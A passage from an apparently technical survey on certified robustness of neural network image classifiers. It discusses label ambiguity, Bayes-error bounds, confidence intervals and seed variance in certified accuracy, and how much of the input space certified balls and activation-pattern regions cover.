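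The goldfinch also shows why no choice of radius completely solves the problem. A network certified at distance 19 must give the goldfinch and the pineapple the same label. With a smaller certified radius it can tell them apart, but it has no guarantee against imperceptible noise of size 19. A distance measure that always put images with the same label closer together than images with different labels would avoid this conflict. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, since one could then classify any image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

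### When a counterexample is not an error

The same assumption can make a network look worse than it is. A verifier that finds a nearby input with a different prediction reports a counterexample, even if the new prediction is reasonable. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They imagine an oracle, a domain expert who can give an ambiguous image more than one label. They call a counterexample a false positive if the network predicts one of the oracle's labels for it.

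Afzal and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on six networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. People could not judge thousands of counterexamples, so they used a group of other networks, nine for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10, in place of a human oracle. They accepted any label that about 30% of the group chose. They also checked the results by hand for one network per dataset, at L-infinity radius 0.03.

| | Counterexamples | False positives according to the group | False positives according to the hand check |
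|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 695 | 48 (6.9%) | 79 (11.4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 615 | 12 (2.0%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The paper reports a hand-checked MNIST rate of 12.86%, but its counts give 11.4%. The group was a poor substitute for a person because it missed 44 of the 79 false positives on MNIST and 27 of the 35 on CIFAR-10.

A change of 0.03 is unlikely to turn a clear 0 into a 6. More likely, some test images were ambiguous from the start, and Afzal and colleagues show one labelled 0 that also resembles a 6. So at ordinary radii, the assumption seems to fail mainly for images whose label was already doubtful.

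They also tried a more lenient check that accepts any prediction in the ball that matches one of the group's labels for the original image. For the MNIST network in the table, false positives fell from 79 to 22, but the number of certified images rose only from 294 to 307. Most of the counterexamples were real errors, so allowing for ambiguity did not make this network look much more robust.

### Why separated images do not settle the question

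The best evidence for the usual assumption, that the true label stays the same within the certified region, is the distance between images with different labels. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured these distances in standard datasets and found them well above the usual radii. If that holds for the whole distribution, conflicting labels do not prevent a classifier from being both accurate and robust at those radii.

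Suppose inputs with different labels are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier gives each point the label of the nearest class. If x belongs to class A and x′ is less than r from x, then x′ is less than r from class A and more than r from every other class. The classifier therefore predicts A everywhere within distance r of x, so its robust accuracy is 100% under the constant-in-the-ball definition at any radius below r.

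This result doesn't contradict the study of altered digits, because the two concern different images. The separation is between images that someone had already collected and labelled. The altered digits were new, and nobody had measured their distances from other images.

Suppose that inputs in the running example never fall between 0.4 and 0.6, although the true label still changes at 0.5. Inputs with different labels are then at least 0.2 apart. A classifier with its threshold at 0.58 labels all of them correctly. It has a valid certificate of radius 0.15 at 0.38, because it predicts 0 everywhere from 0.23 to 0.53. This radius is smaller than the separation, but the certified region still contains the points between 0.5 and 0.53, whose true label is 1.

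The true label also has to change somewhere between any two images with different labels. Their midpoint, the pixel-by-pixel average, is equally far from both and cannot have both labels, so for at least one image the label has changed or become unclear within half the distance between them. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so two different digits usually lie almost 1 apart under L-infinity, and the midpoint is about 0.5 from each. It is therefore unsurprising that people saw new digits at 0.4.

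Tramèr and colleagues similarly explain how a network can be too robust and still do well on the test set. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so even an unlimited supply might never include the altered digits. The network can then rely on patterns that hold only in such tidy data. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, even after changes of 0.4 per pixel, but is probably a poor guide to handwritten digits in general.

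They also construct a task in which this happens. The first coordinate of each input is +1/2 or −1/2, and its sign is the true label. The second coordinate is +1 or −1 and, in the cleaned-up data, almost always has the same sign as the first. A classifier that reads only the second coordinate has nearly perfect robust accuracy at L-infinity radius 0.99. Yet changing the first coordinate by slightly more than 0.5 reverses the true label. Neither training nor testing on the cleaned-up data would reveal the problem.

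One remedy is to train on more varied data. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the training digits, robustness at large radii became harder to achieve. The networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

### A limit from uncertain labels

Some images have no certain label even before anyone alters them. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, show a photograph that looks like a cat but might be the back of a dog. If the same input sometimes has one label and sometimes another, no classifier can always be right. The lowest error rate that any classifier can reach is the Bayes error,

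β = E[1 − maxₖ P(label k | x)],

where the expectation is over inputs x. Zhang and Sun use this idea to calculate an upper bound on certified robust accuracy that does not depend on the network.

The derivation starts by requiring a robust classifier to assign each input's label to every point in the ball around it. Zhang and Sun model this by spreading the probability of each labelled input evenly over its ball, which blurs the distribution of every class (an operation called convolution). Where the blurred classes overlap, points receive conflicting labels. Blurring cannot lower the Bayes error, because choosing one class for all the inputs blurred into a point cannot be more accurate than choosing the most likely class for each input separately.

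The upper bound comes from splitting the blurred distribution into two parts. Every input within distance ε of a boundary between the most likely classes counts as lost, because the ball around it crosses the boundary. Elsewhere, the loss is the chance that the most likely label is wrong. The upper bound is one minus the total loss. In the running example, the Bayes error before blurring is zero because every input has one definite label. After blurring at radius 0.05, inputs between 0.45 and 0.55 have mixed labels and the Bayes error is 0.025. The boundary is at 0.5, inputs within 0.05 of it make up 0.10 of the distribution, and no other input has an uncertain label. The bound is therefore 0.90, which equals the perfect classifier's score.

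Zhang and Sun calculate an upper bound of 67.49% on certified robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at L-infinity radius 2/255. They report that the best result rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, and they take the remaining gap as a sign that robustness can still improve. They see little room for improvement on Moons, an artificial two-dimensional task, where the bound at radius 0.15 is 85.72% and a network with certified training reached 84.24%.

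Zhang and Sun also consider a stricter requirement, close to exact-in-the-ball accuracy, under which the prediction for each neighbour must match that neighbour's own label. An input can never meet it if its label or any neighbour's label is uncertain. They estimated the effect by sampling many neighbours. The score of their certified CIFAR-10 network fell from 60.12% to 54.26%, and that of a network for FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, fell from 73.78% to 41.66%. On Moons the score fell to almost zero, because the two classes overlap and a large enough sample of neighbours almost always includes a conflicting label.

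Zhang and Sun knew the exact distribution for Moons, but the distribution of photographs is unknown. They estimated it by kernel density estimation, which places a small cloud of probability around each available image and adds the clouds together. The width of the clouds helps determine how much the classes overlap, and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates, too many for the available images to cover densely. The results therefore depend heavily on the estimate. Zhang and Sun put the Bayes error of the two image collections at 3.1% to 5.2% and the total loss at 25.0% to 32.7%, so most of the loss comes from blurring the estimated classes rather than from images whose labels were already uncertain.

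The bound also conflicts with the result on separated classes. If differently labelled CIFAR-10 images are much more than 4/255 apart, the nearest-class rule gets 100% on them at radius 2/255, well above the bound of 67.49%. Part of the conflict comes from the formula. Suppose that only two inputs occur, 0 with label 0 and 1 with label 1, equally often. At radius 0.4, a classifier with its threshold at 0.5 is right and constant throughout both balls, so its certified robust accuracy is 100%. The formula first spreads the inputs over the intervals from −0.4 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1.4. It then subtracts the quarter of these spread-out inputs that lie within 0.4 of the other interval, which gives an upper bound of 75%. The results differ because the formula measures robustness around inputs that the blurring has moved, while certified accuracy uses the original inputs.

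Zhang and Sun reply to the argument from separation that taking and compressing photographs loses information, so some labels must be uncertain. They note that human annotators disagreed on the label for more than a third of CIFAR-10 images, though some of that disagreement may come from carelessness. Where the label is uncertain, no certificate can remove the error. But the 67.49% figure depends on a particular estimate of the distribution and on a formula that can be too pessimistic, so it is weak evidence of a hard limit for CIFAR-10. The nearest-class rule shows only that an accurate and robust classifier exists for the collected images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* cautions that this does not imply a network could learn one from data.

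## Certified robust accuracy as an estimate from a sample

A certified robust accuracy of 60% on 10,000 test images describes only those images, because the verifier checked no others. The figure is an estimate when applied to new images.

Each image has a score Z, which is 1 if the network classifies it correctly and the verifier issues a certificate, and 0 otherwise. For an image drawn at random from the input distribution, Z equals 1 with some unknown probability r. The published percentage is the average score over n images, which is an estimate of r. Although each certificate is a proof, inferring r from n images is a matter of statistics, as in an opinion poll.

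For the estimate to be reliable, the test images must be drawn independently from the distribution of interest, so it may not hold for images from elsewhere. Near-copies are not independent. If a test set contains 30 video frames of each of 100 road signs, and all frames of a sign get the same score, the 3,000 images carry no more information than 100 images, one per sign. The network must also be fixed before the test. Its score on the training images is usually too high because training fits the network to them, and its score on the test images can be too high if someone uses them to choose between networks.

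### The binomial interval

Under these conditions the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, and the usual 95% interval for r is

r̂ ± 1.96 √(r̂(1 − r̂)/n),

where r̂ is the observed share. If many people each drew a fresh test set and calculated this interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain r. For 60% on 10,000 images the margin is about 1 point, and for 50% on 500 images it is about 4.4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

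Sample sizes vary widely because certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues certified the full CIFAR-10 test set but only 500 ImageNet images, which took 110 seconds each, about 15 hours in total. The small sample makes their ImageNet results less precise than they look.

| L2 radius | Noise level σ | Certified robust accuracy | 95% interval from 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 44.6% to 53.4% |
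| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 32.8% to 41.2% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 19% | 15.6% to 22.4% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 9.2% to 14.8% |

### When every image passes

The formula fails when all the images pass, because it then gives a margin of zero. In the running example, all five tested inputs passed, although the true share is 0.85. This would happen in about 44% of random samples of five (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44).

If each input passes with probability r, all n pass with probability rⁿ. When all n pass, values of r that make this probability less than 5% are implausible. Ruling them out gives the exact lower bound r ≥ 0.05^(1/n), which is only 55% for five inputs. The same formula applies to a unanimous vote in randomized smoothing, where n counts noisy copies instead of inputs.

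For large n, the bound on the failure probability, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is almost exactly 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. So if 10,000 images all pass, as many as 3 in 10,000 new ones could still fail. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about 3 million images with no failures. At the 15 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues needed for CIFAR-10, certifying that many would take one graphics card about 17 months. One failure among the n images raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

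The same calculation applies when no image passes. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, give the certified accuracy of several adversarially trained networks as approximately zero, because their verifier certified none of the first 10 images within 1,000 seconds each. With 10 images, the 95% upper bound on certified accuracy is 26%. These images are too few to establish a value near zero, though such a value is plausible because verifiers often fail to certify inputs to such networks.

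### Images the verifier leaves undecided

The interval accounts only for the uncertainty from sampling the test images. A larger test set does not correct for robust images that the verifier fails to certify, so the certified share remains a lower bound on the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and robustly.

An attack gives an upper bound, because an image with a known adversarial example is not robust. Melis and colleagues computed both bounds for a CIFAR-10 network at L-infinity radius 2/255. For each correctly classified image, they first ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. If it found no adversarial example, they tried a series of increasingly powerful verifiers, ending with the branch-and-bound stage of α,β-CROWN. They certified 65.08% of the images, and AutoAttack failed on 68.39%. The true robust accuracy on these images lies between those two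 figures, and 3.31% of the images remain undecided.

The gap was far wider for the adversarially trained network used to train this one. Its certified accuracy was "approximately zero", but it classified 72.41% of images correctly under the attack. Its true robust accuracy on the test images could therefore be almost anything up to 72%.

The result can also depend on the computer. Melis and colleagues report 65.20% elsewhere in the paper for what appears to be the same network, with the same clean accuracy of 79.21%. They ran the verifier on several types of graphics processor. A faster processor completes more proofs before the time limit, which may explain the difference.

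Randomized smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies cannot certify a radius above about 3.8σ, so certified accuracy can also understate robustness. For σ = 0.25, certified accuracy is zero beyond a radius of about 0.95, however robust the classifier is.

### False certificates from randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also introduces a small error in the opposite direction, because each certificate may be false with probability up to α, here 0.001. Cohen and colleagues therefore call the share of images that pass the procedure the "approximate certified test set accuracy". Appendix D of their paper converts this share into a high-probability bound on the true certified accuracy.

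Such a bound follows from counting how many mistakes chance can produce. Suppose the test set has m images, Y of them pass, and the smoothed classifier is really right and robust on T of them. Each of the other m − T images passes with probability at most α. On average, therefore, Y is at most T + α(m − T), which rearranges to

T/m ≥ (Y/m − α)/(1 − α).

With Y/m = 0.49 and α = 0.001, the right-hand side is 0.4895. This holds only on average, so the bound needs an allowance for an unlucky run. If the noise is independent for each image, Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent variables can stray from its mean, supplies one. With probability at least 1 − ρ,

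T/m ≥ [Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)] / (1 − α).

With ρ = 0.05, the correction lowers 49% on 500 images to 48.4%. On 10,000 images, it would lower the figure by less than 0.2 points. Cohen and colleagues found the difference negligible when α is small, so they skip the correction and report the approximate figure. That seems reasonable, since the uncertainty from using only 500 images is 4.4 points.

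A larger problem is that the certificates describe the exact majority vote, but a deployed program takes a vote over a limited number of noisy copies and abstains if the vote is too close. On ordinary ImageNet images with σ = 0.25, the program abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie and make the program abstain often. A certified accuracy of 49% therefore doesn't mean that the deployed program will answer correctly on 49% of images under attack, because it may abstain.

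### Choosing between networks on the test images

Suppose a laboratory trains 20 networks, each with a true certified accuracy of 60%, tests them all on the same 10,000 images and publishes the best result. If the networks' sampling errors are independent, the best score will average about 60.9%, or about 64% with only 500 images. The overstatement is smaller in practice, because the networks tend to fail on many of the same images.

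Choices of this kind are common. For each radius in the ImageNet table above, Cohen and colleagues report the noise level that did best, apparently on the same 500 images. Melis and colleagues trained networks for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 with four different teachers, which are existing networks whose outputs the new network learns to match. The certified accuracies were 35.21%, 35.61%, 35.60% and 35.84%. They chose the last teacher and reported 35.84% as their main result, 0.32 points above the best earlier ReLU network. The lead would have been less than 0.1 points with two of the other teachers, and there would have been no lead with the third.

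When a network is chosen from several that were all fixed in advance, a wider margin of error can account for the choice. By Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any value of r, the error for one network on 10,000 images is below 1.4 points with 95% probability. A margin of 2.3 points covers 1,000 networks at once with the same probability. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the square root of the logarithm of the number of networks.

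This argument fails when researchers see earlier test results and design new networks in response. The number of networks they might have built is then unknown and possibly very large. Researchers have used CIFAR-10 for many years, so its test images have influenced the design of many methods. An evaluator can avoid the problem by testing the final network once, on images that played no part in any earlier choice.

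### Training the same network ten times

Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order. A number called the seed determines both, so changing only the seed produces a different network. Le and Cao (2026) measured how much the certified share varies between seeds in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*.

Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten to tell whether photographs of the Martian surface showed frost. They stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% test accuracy on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images of each dataset, with a limit of five minutes per image. They also split each set of 100 images in half and calculated the correlation between the ten networks' results on the two halves.

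| Dataset | L-infinity radius | Mean certified share | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

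The MNIST networks were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points, yet their certified shares differed by as much as 83 points. Sampling error cannot explain a gap that large, since its standard deviation is about 5 points for 100 images. The near-perfect correlation between the halves shows that the differences persist on other images from the same collection.

The evidence from Mars is weaker. At the three radii missing from the table, the standard deviations were between 4.9 and 6.3 points, so 11.8 was an outlier. At most radii, the spread was not much larger than sampling error. Le and Cao interpret the low correlations as a sign that a lucky seed may lose its advantage on new images. But 50 images give a standard error of about 7 points, so real differences of a few points could go undetected. With only ten networks, an observed correlation of 0.31 is also compatible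 with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.8.

Le and Cao compare these spreads with the gains claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gives a confidence interval. The largest gain in each paper ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points. The standard deviation on MNIST was clearly larger than all of these gains. For Mars, the statistical test used the outlying spread of 11.8 points, which was significantly larger than a gain of 8.5 points (p = 0.046) but not significantly larger than a gain of 9.85 points (p = 0.17).

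This comparison probably exaggerates the problem for the published gains. Le and Cao used ordinary training, whereas many of the methods they compare against train networks specifically for robustness or easy certification. When Melis and colleagues trained three such methods with three seeds each, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the standard deviations were 0.15, 0.32 and 0.90 points. Variation of this size might explain a gain of half a point, but not one of 5 points.

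Le and Cao also object to choosing the seed with the highest certified share. That choice seems acceptable for someone who wants to deploy one network, because the network's certificates remain valid however it was chosen. Its score on the images used to choose it is too high, but a fresh test set gives an unbiased score.

For a claim about a training method, the sample is the set of training runs rather than the test images. Ten runs with a mean of 54.3% and a standard deviation of 28.9 points give a 95% interval of roughly 34% to 75% for the method's average. Testing each of the ten networks on a million images would barely narrow this interval.

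### What one percentage at one radius hides

Part of the spread on MNIST comes from measuring at a single radius. The mean certified share falls from 81.6% at radius 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 percentage points for every 0.001. A network whose certificates hold up to a slightly larger radius can therefore score far higher than another at 0.007, though the two might score the same at much smaller or larger radii.

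Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, propose reporting the whole distribution of critical ε values across correctly classified images. An image's critical ε is the largest L-infinity perturbation that provably leaves its prediction correct. They searched for it among 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399 using a form of binary search, which took only about a dozen verifier runs per image. The share of these images with a critical ε of at least 0.04, for example, is their certified robust accuracy at radius 0.04.

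Bosman and colleagues ran 2,301 searches for the largest radius within which a network is robust around an image. They used 12 MNIST networks with ordinary training, and the first 100 training images and first 100 test images. In 61 of the searches (2.6%), a time-out or other failure left a wider gap than usual between the largest certified radius and the smallest radius with a known counterexample. In those cases they recorded the certified radius, which is a lower bound on the true one.

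Which of two networks is more robust can depend on the radius. At 0.012, a value common in earlier work, one network was robust on 100% of the training images it classified correctly and another on 93%. At 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%. A reader who saw only the results at 0.012 would pick the first network, which is a poor choice if perturbations of 0.04 are possible.

A percentage also doesn't show which images fail. Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by critical ε for each network. On test images, the average correlation between two networks' rankings was only 0.39, and the lowest was 0.13. Two networks with the same certified accuracy can therefore be vulnerable on quite different images, which matters if some images are more important than others.

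A full distribution is still estimated from a sample, and a confidence interval calculated for one radius does not hold for many radii at once. Bosman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the distributions for training and test images, and concluded that training images are enough for analysing a network's overall robustness. But with about 100 images in each group, their test detects a difference only if the two curves are at least about 19 percentage points apart at some radius.

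They also found that 11 of the 12 distributions were compatible with a log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the critical ε follows a bell curve. They suggest that this could let researchers judge a network's robustness without testing many images. It might work for typical images, but rare failures are harder to predict. Suppose the median critical ε is 0.04 and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5. The curve then predicts that 0.3% of images have a critical ε below 0.01. A sample of 100 images would usually contain none of these, so it can't show whether the prediction is right. Without the curve, finding no failures in 100 images supports only an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. The log-normal curve also did not fit most of the networks with adversarial training.

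### What a result of 65.08% supports

Melis and colleagues train a CIFAR-10 network for certification at radius 2/255 using two penalties. One compares the network's output on attacked images with an adversarially trained teacher's output on the originals, and the other uses interval bound propagation to make the network easier to certify. The new network has a clean accuracy of 79.21%, compared with 88.67% for the teacher. The verifier can certify the new network on 65.08% of images, but it certified the teacher on none of the ten images tried.

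Melis and colleagues certified the network on what they call the validation set, presumably the standard CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images. Let r be the probability that the network correctly classifies a new image from the same distribution and that their verification procedure, with its time limits, certifies the prediction at L-infinity radius 2/255. With 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for r is 64.1% to 66.0%, provided that the images are independent draws and the network was fixed before the test. Among the next 1,000 such images, we should expect about 651 to be both correctly classified and certified, and the number should usually fall between 620 and 682.

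The result does not show in advance which images those are. Someone who needs a certificate for a new image has to run the verifier on it, for up to 1,000 seconds. If the verifier certifies the prediction, the probability that it is right could still be as low as 76%, based on the clean and certified accuracies alone. Melis and colleagues marked misclassified images as uncertified without running the verifier, so their results do not show whether the probability is higher.

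The network was probably not entirely fixed before the test, either. Melis and colleagues adjusted the weight of the two penalties using several measurements, including certified accuracy, apparently on the same images. They describe this tuning as minimal, so the resulting overstatement is probably small, but the binomial interval does not account for it.

The figure alone does not show that the method beats earlier ones. The best earlier result for a ReLU network was 64.60%, which is 0.48 points lower and inside the interval. The lead could still be statistically significant, because both networks were tested on the same images, and images on which they agree do not affect the difference between their scores. It would be significant if the networks had different outcomes on fewer than about 6% of the images, but that share cannot be calculated from the two percentages. Even a significant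 lead would show only that one trained network was better than the other.

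## How much of the input space certified regions cover

A certified robust accuracy of 65% means that a verifier run on new images should succeed on about 65% of them. But the existing certificates determine the network's prediction for a new image only if the image lies inside one of the certified balls, where the network must give it the same class as the ball's centre.

### Two measures of coverage

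Let C be the set of inputs that lie in at least one certified ball. Coverage by volume is the share of the input space that C fills,

vol(C) / vol(input space).

Coverage by probability is the chance that an input drawn from the input distribution lies in C, written P(x ∈ C).

In the running example the two are equal, because the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. The five tested inputs 0.1, 0.3, 0.45, 0.7 and 0.9, each certified at radius 0.05, cover half the interval. At their full certified radii of 0.5 and 0.3, the certificates at 0.1 and 0.9 together cover everything except the point 0.6.

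With other distributions the two measures can be far apart, and neither determines the other. If all inputs fall between 0.10 and 0.11, the single ball of radius 0.05 around 0.1 covers 10% of the volume and 100% of the inputs. If all inputs fall between 0.51 and 0.64, the five balls of radius 0.05 still cover half the volume but none of the inputs.

Sometimes people want regions that cover a large share of the observed inputs but little of the input space by volume. Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, generate rules for networks that control video streaming and internet traffic. Each rule pairs a box of inputs with the outputs allowed there, which they derive from older algorithms that engineers trust. They require the boxes to contain a minimum share of the relevant observed inputs, then look for the boxes with the smallest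 total volume. They minimize volume because a larger box extends a rule to inputs on which nobody has observed the trusted algorithms.

### The volume of a ball among images

Ten intervals of width 0.1 cover the line from 0 to 1. A unit square needs a 10 by 10 grid of boxes of that width, and each additional coordinate multiplies the number of boxes by ten. Five coordinates need 100,000 boxes. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, has 784 coordinates, so covering the space of all such images takes 10^784 boxes.

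An L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 is a box with sides of length 0.2, since each pixel can go up or down by 0.1. For images of 784 pixels, its volume is 0.2^784, or about 10^−548. Part of the ball usually lies outside the image space, because a black pixel can't get any darker, so the ball fills at most this fraction of the space.

| Input | Coordinates | Boxes of width 0.1 needed | Largest share filled by one ball of radius 0.1 |
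|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Five measurements | 5 | 100,000 | 0.0003 |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 10^784 | 10^−548 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 10^3072 | 10^−2147 |

Certifying all 60,000 MNIST training images at this radius would raise the covered share to at most 6 × 10^−544, which is still effectively zero. Larger balls don't help much either, because a box that fills just 1% of the space has sides of length 0.994, so every pixel can take almost any value. Digital images have only 256 brightness levels, but counting the images in one ball, instead of measuring its volume, still gives a share of about 10^−549.

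A certified region can grow by a very large factor and still cover almost none of the input space. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) points out that raising the radius on CIFAR-10 from 0.012 to 0.12 makes the region 10^3072 times bigger. The bigger region still fills at most about 10^−1904 of the space.

Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, say that local specifications "only sparsely cover the input space" and give no guarantee for inputs far from known ones. They also think a network is highly likely to receive such inputs in use. The volume calculation supports the claim about coverage but not the claim about use. A point drawn uniformly from the image space has a random brightness at every pixel and looks like television static. Almost all of the volume consists of such images, which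 a digit classifier may never receive. If every real digit lay within 0.1 of one of ten templates, ten balls of that radius would cover all real digits while filling almost none of the space. Whether real digits are that close together has to be measured.

### Do new images fall inside old balls?

Geng, Le and colleagues compared the distances between MNIST images with the radii verifiers use. They found that even the two closest images in each class were clearly more than 0.05 apart under L-infinity, and 0.05 was the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. Balls around the training images covered 0% of the test images. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), Geng, Wang and colleagues again found zero coverage at radius 0.2.

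None of the 10,000 test images lies within 0.2 of a training image, so by the rule of three, regions of that radius around the training images cover less than about 0.03% of new digits, with 95% confidence. This bound depends only on the distances between images, so it holds even if every training image has a valid certificate at radius 0.2.

A network can have high certified robust accuracy even if its certified regions cover little of the input space, because a verifier may still certify most of the test images.

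Two images of the same digit can be almost 1 apart in L-infinity distance, just as images of different digits can. If two people write the digit 1 almost identically, but one stroke is a pixel wider, some pixel is nearly white in one image and nearly black in the other.

Both papers illustrate this with a test image of a 1. The nearest of about 6,000 training images of that digit is 0.53 away, but altering that training image by a distance of only 0.2 can make the network misclassify it as an 8.

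Even a perfect verifier with unlimited time could not extend the certificate from the training image to the test image, because the prediction is not constant within 0.2 of the training image. In the later paper, Geng and colleagues attribute this limitation to the use of balls as the specification, not to the verification engines.

A more robust network would have larger true radii, but these are also limited. Every pixel value is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so the ball of radius 0.5 around any image contains the uniformly grey image. If a training image of a 1 has a certificate of radius 0.5 or more, the network must classify the grey image as a 1, so no image with a different prediction can have a certificate that large. At most one of the ten digits can therefore have certificates that reach 0.53. Radii between 0.2 and 0.5 remain possible and might cover some new digits, although people already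 read many digits altered by 0.4 as a different digit.

More training images would bring the nearest neighbour closer, but probably very slowly. If handwritten 1s varied smoothly in ten independent ways, reducing the nearest-neighbour distance from 0.53 to 0.2 would take about 17,000 times as many images, or roughly 100 million images of this one digit.

### Regions defined by active neurons

A certified region doesn't have to be a ball. Geng and colleagues proposed defining regions by which neurons in the network are active. A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive. Two images whose pixel values differ greatly can activate nearly the same neurons.

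The two-neuron network from the first section has hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its margin in favour of one class is h₁ − h₂. Both inputs range from −1 to 1. Whenever h₁ is active and h₂ is inactive, the margin equals x₁ + x₂, which is positive, so the network predicts that class. This certifies a quarter of the input square. The region contains both (−0.5, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.6), which are 1.0 apart, even though any certified ball around the first point must have a radius below 0.05.

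For a real network, the method runs every training image of one class, such as the digit 1, through the network and records which neurons are active. It then builds a pattern, fixing a neuron as active if it is active on at least a share δ of these images and as inactive if it is active on at most 1 − δ of them. The pattern leaves out all other neurons. The candidate region is every possible input that matches the pattern. A verifier then tries to prove that the network classifies every input in the region as a 1. Fixing a neuron as active or inactive simplifies the proof because its ReLU becomes a linear function or a constant zero.

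With a high δ, the pattern includes only neurons that behave almost identically on all the training images, so it has fewer conditions and more images match it. The published counts for the ten MNIST digits add up to the following totals for the 10,000 test images.

| δ | Test images that match their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97.5% | 208 |
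| 0.99 | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 7.8% | 0 |

At δ = 1.00, the patterns are so loose that Geng and colleagues could construct inputs matching the patterns of any two digits at once. At δ = 0.99, they proved that no input can match two patterns. They also proved that the network classifies every input matching the pattern for 1, anywhere in the input space, as a 1. That pattern matches 959 of the 1,135 test images of the digit, or 84%.

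The 84% share for MNIST in the paper's abstract applies only to the digit 1. The shares for the other digits range from 71% to 82%. Matching a pattern is weaker evidence of how the network will classify an input when there is no proof for the whole region. For the digit 9, the verifier found an input that matches the pattern at δ = 0.99 but is classified as a 4. The 959 images in the proved region for 1 make up about 10% of the whole test set, which is still far more than the balls covered.

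In the later paper, Geng and colleagues enlarge the regions by removing unnecessary conditions. They drop one neuron from the pattern, run the verifier again, and restore the neuron if the proof fails or takes too long.

| Digit | Neurons in the pattern, before and after | Test images of the digit covered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 → 480 | 71.5% → 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 → 491 | 70.1% → 98.6% |
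| 4 | 712 → 506 | 75.2% → 97.5% |

These results would be impressive if correct, but there are three reasons for caution. The starting coverage for the digit 1 is 70% in this paper but 84% in the earlier one, although both use the same method and δ. The appendix lists the same pattern sizes and final coverage for several other digits, which looks like a copying error. The paper also accepts patterns that the verifier has proved only within a ball around a reference image. If any of these figures use such patterns, those figures overstate coverage.

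Geng and colleagues also estimate that removing neurons makes the regions up to 10⁹ times larger by volume. But in 784 dimensions, widening the range of every pixel by 2.7% is enough to increase the volume that much. The increase in the share of test images the regions cover is much better evidence that they became more useful.

The method also works on a small network for breast cancer diagnosis, where the final patterns cover 95.35% of the test cases in one class and 94.37% in the other. These percentages are consistent with 41 of 43 cases and 67 of 71, or 108 of 114 in total. The network's accuracy of 95.61% would mean 109 correct predictions on the same 114 cases, so the patterns would cover all but one of the correct predictions.

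### What activation patterns give up

A ball is defined without reference to the network, so an engineer can read "no pixel changes by more than 0.1" and decide whether that describes the disturbances expected in a camera's images. An activation pattern describes inputs only by how the network responds to them. Nobody can tell from a list of 491 neurons whether the region contains only images of a 1 or also noise that the network classifies as a 1.

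High coverage can be trivial if the network itself defines the regions. For example, a digit classifier's prediction is constant on the set of all inputs it classifies as a 1, and the ten such sets, one per digit, cover the whole input space. This requires no verifier and doesn't show whether the network classifies digits well. An activation pattern is more informative, because a new image that matches it has features shared by nearly all training images of the class. But the proof still establishes only that the prediction is constant on the region.

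Even if an image matches a pattern, it may lie close to the edge of the region, and a slight change can switch one of the listed neurons and move the image outside, where the proof no longer applies. Geng and colleagues draw an example for a network with two inputs, in which a training point near the edge of its pattern's region has only a small certifiable ball.

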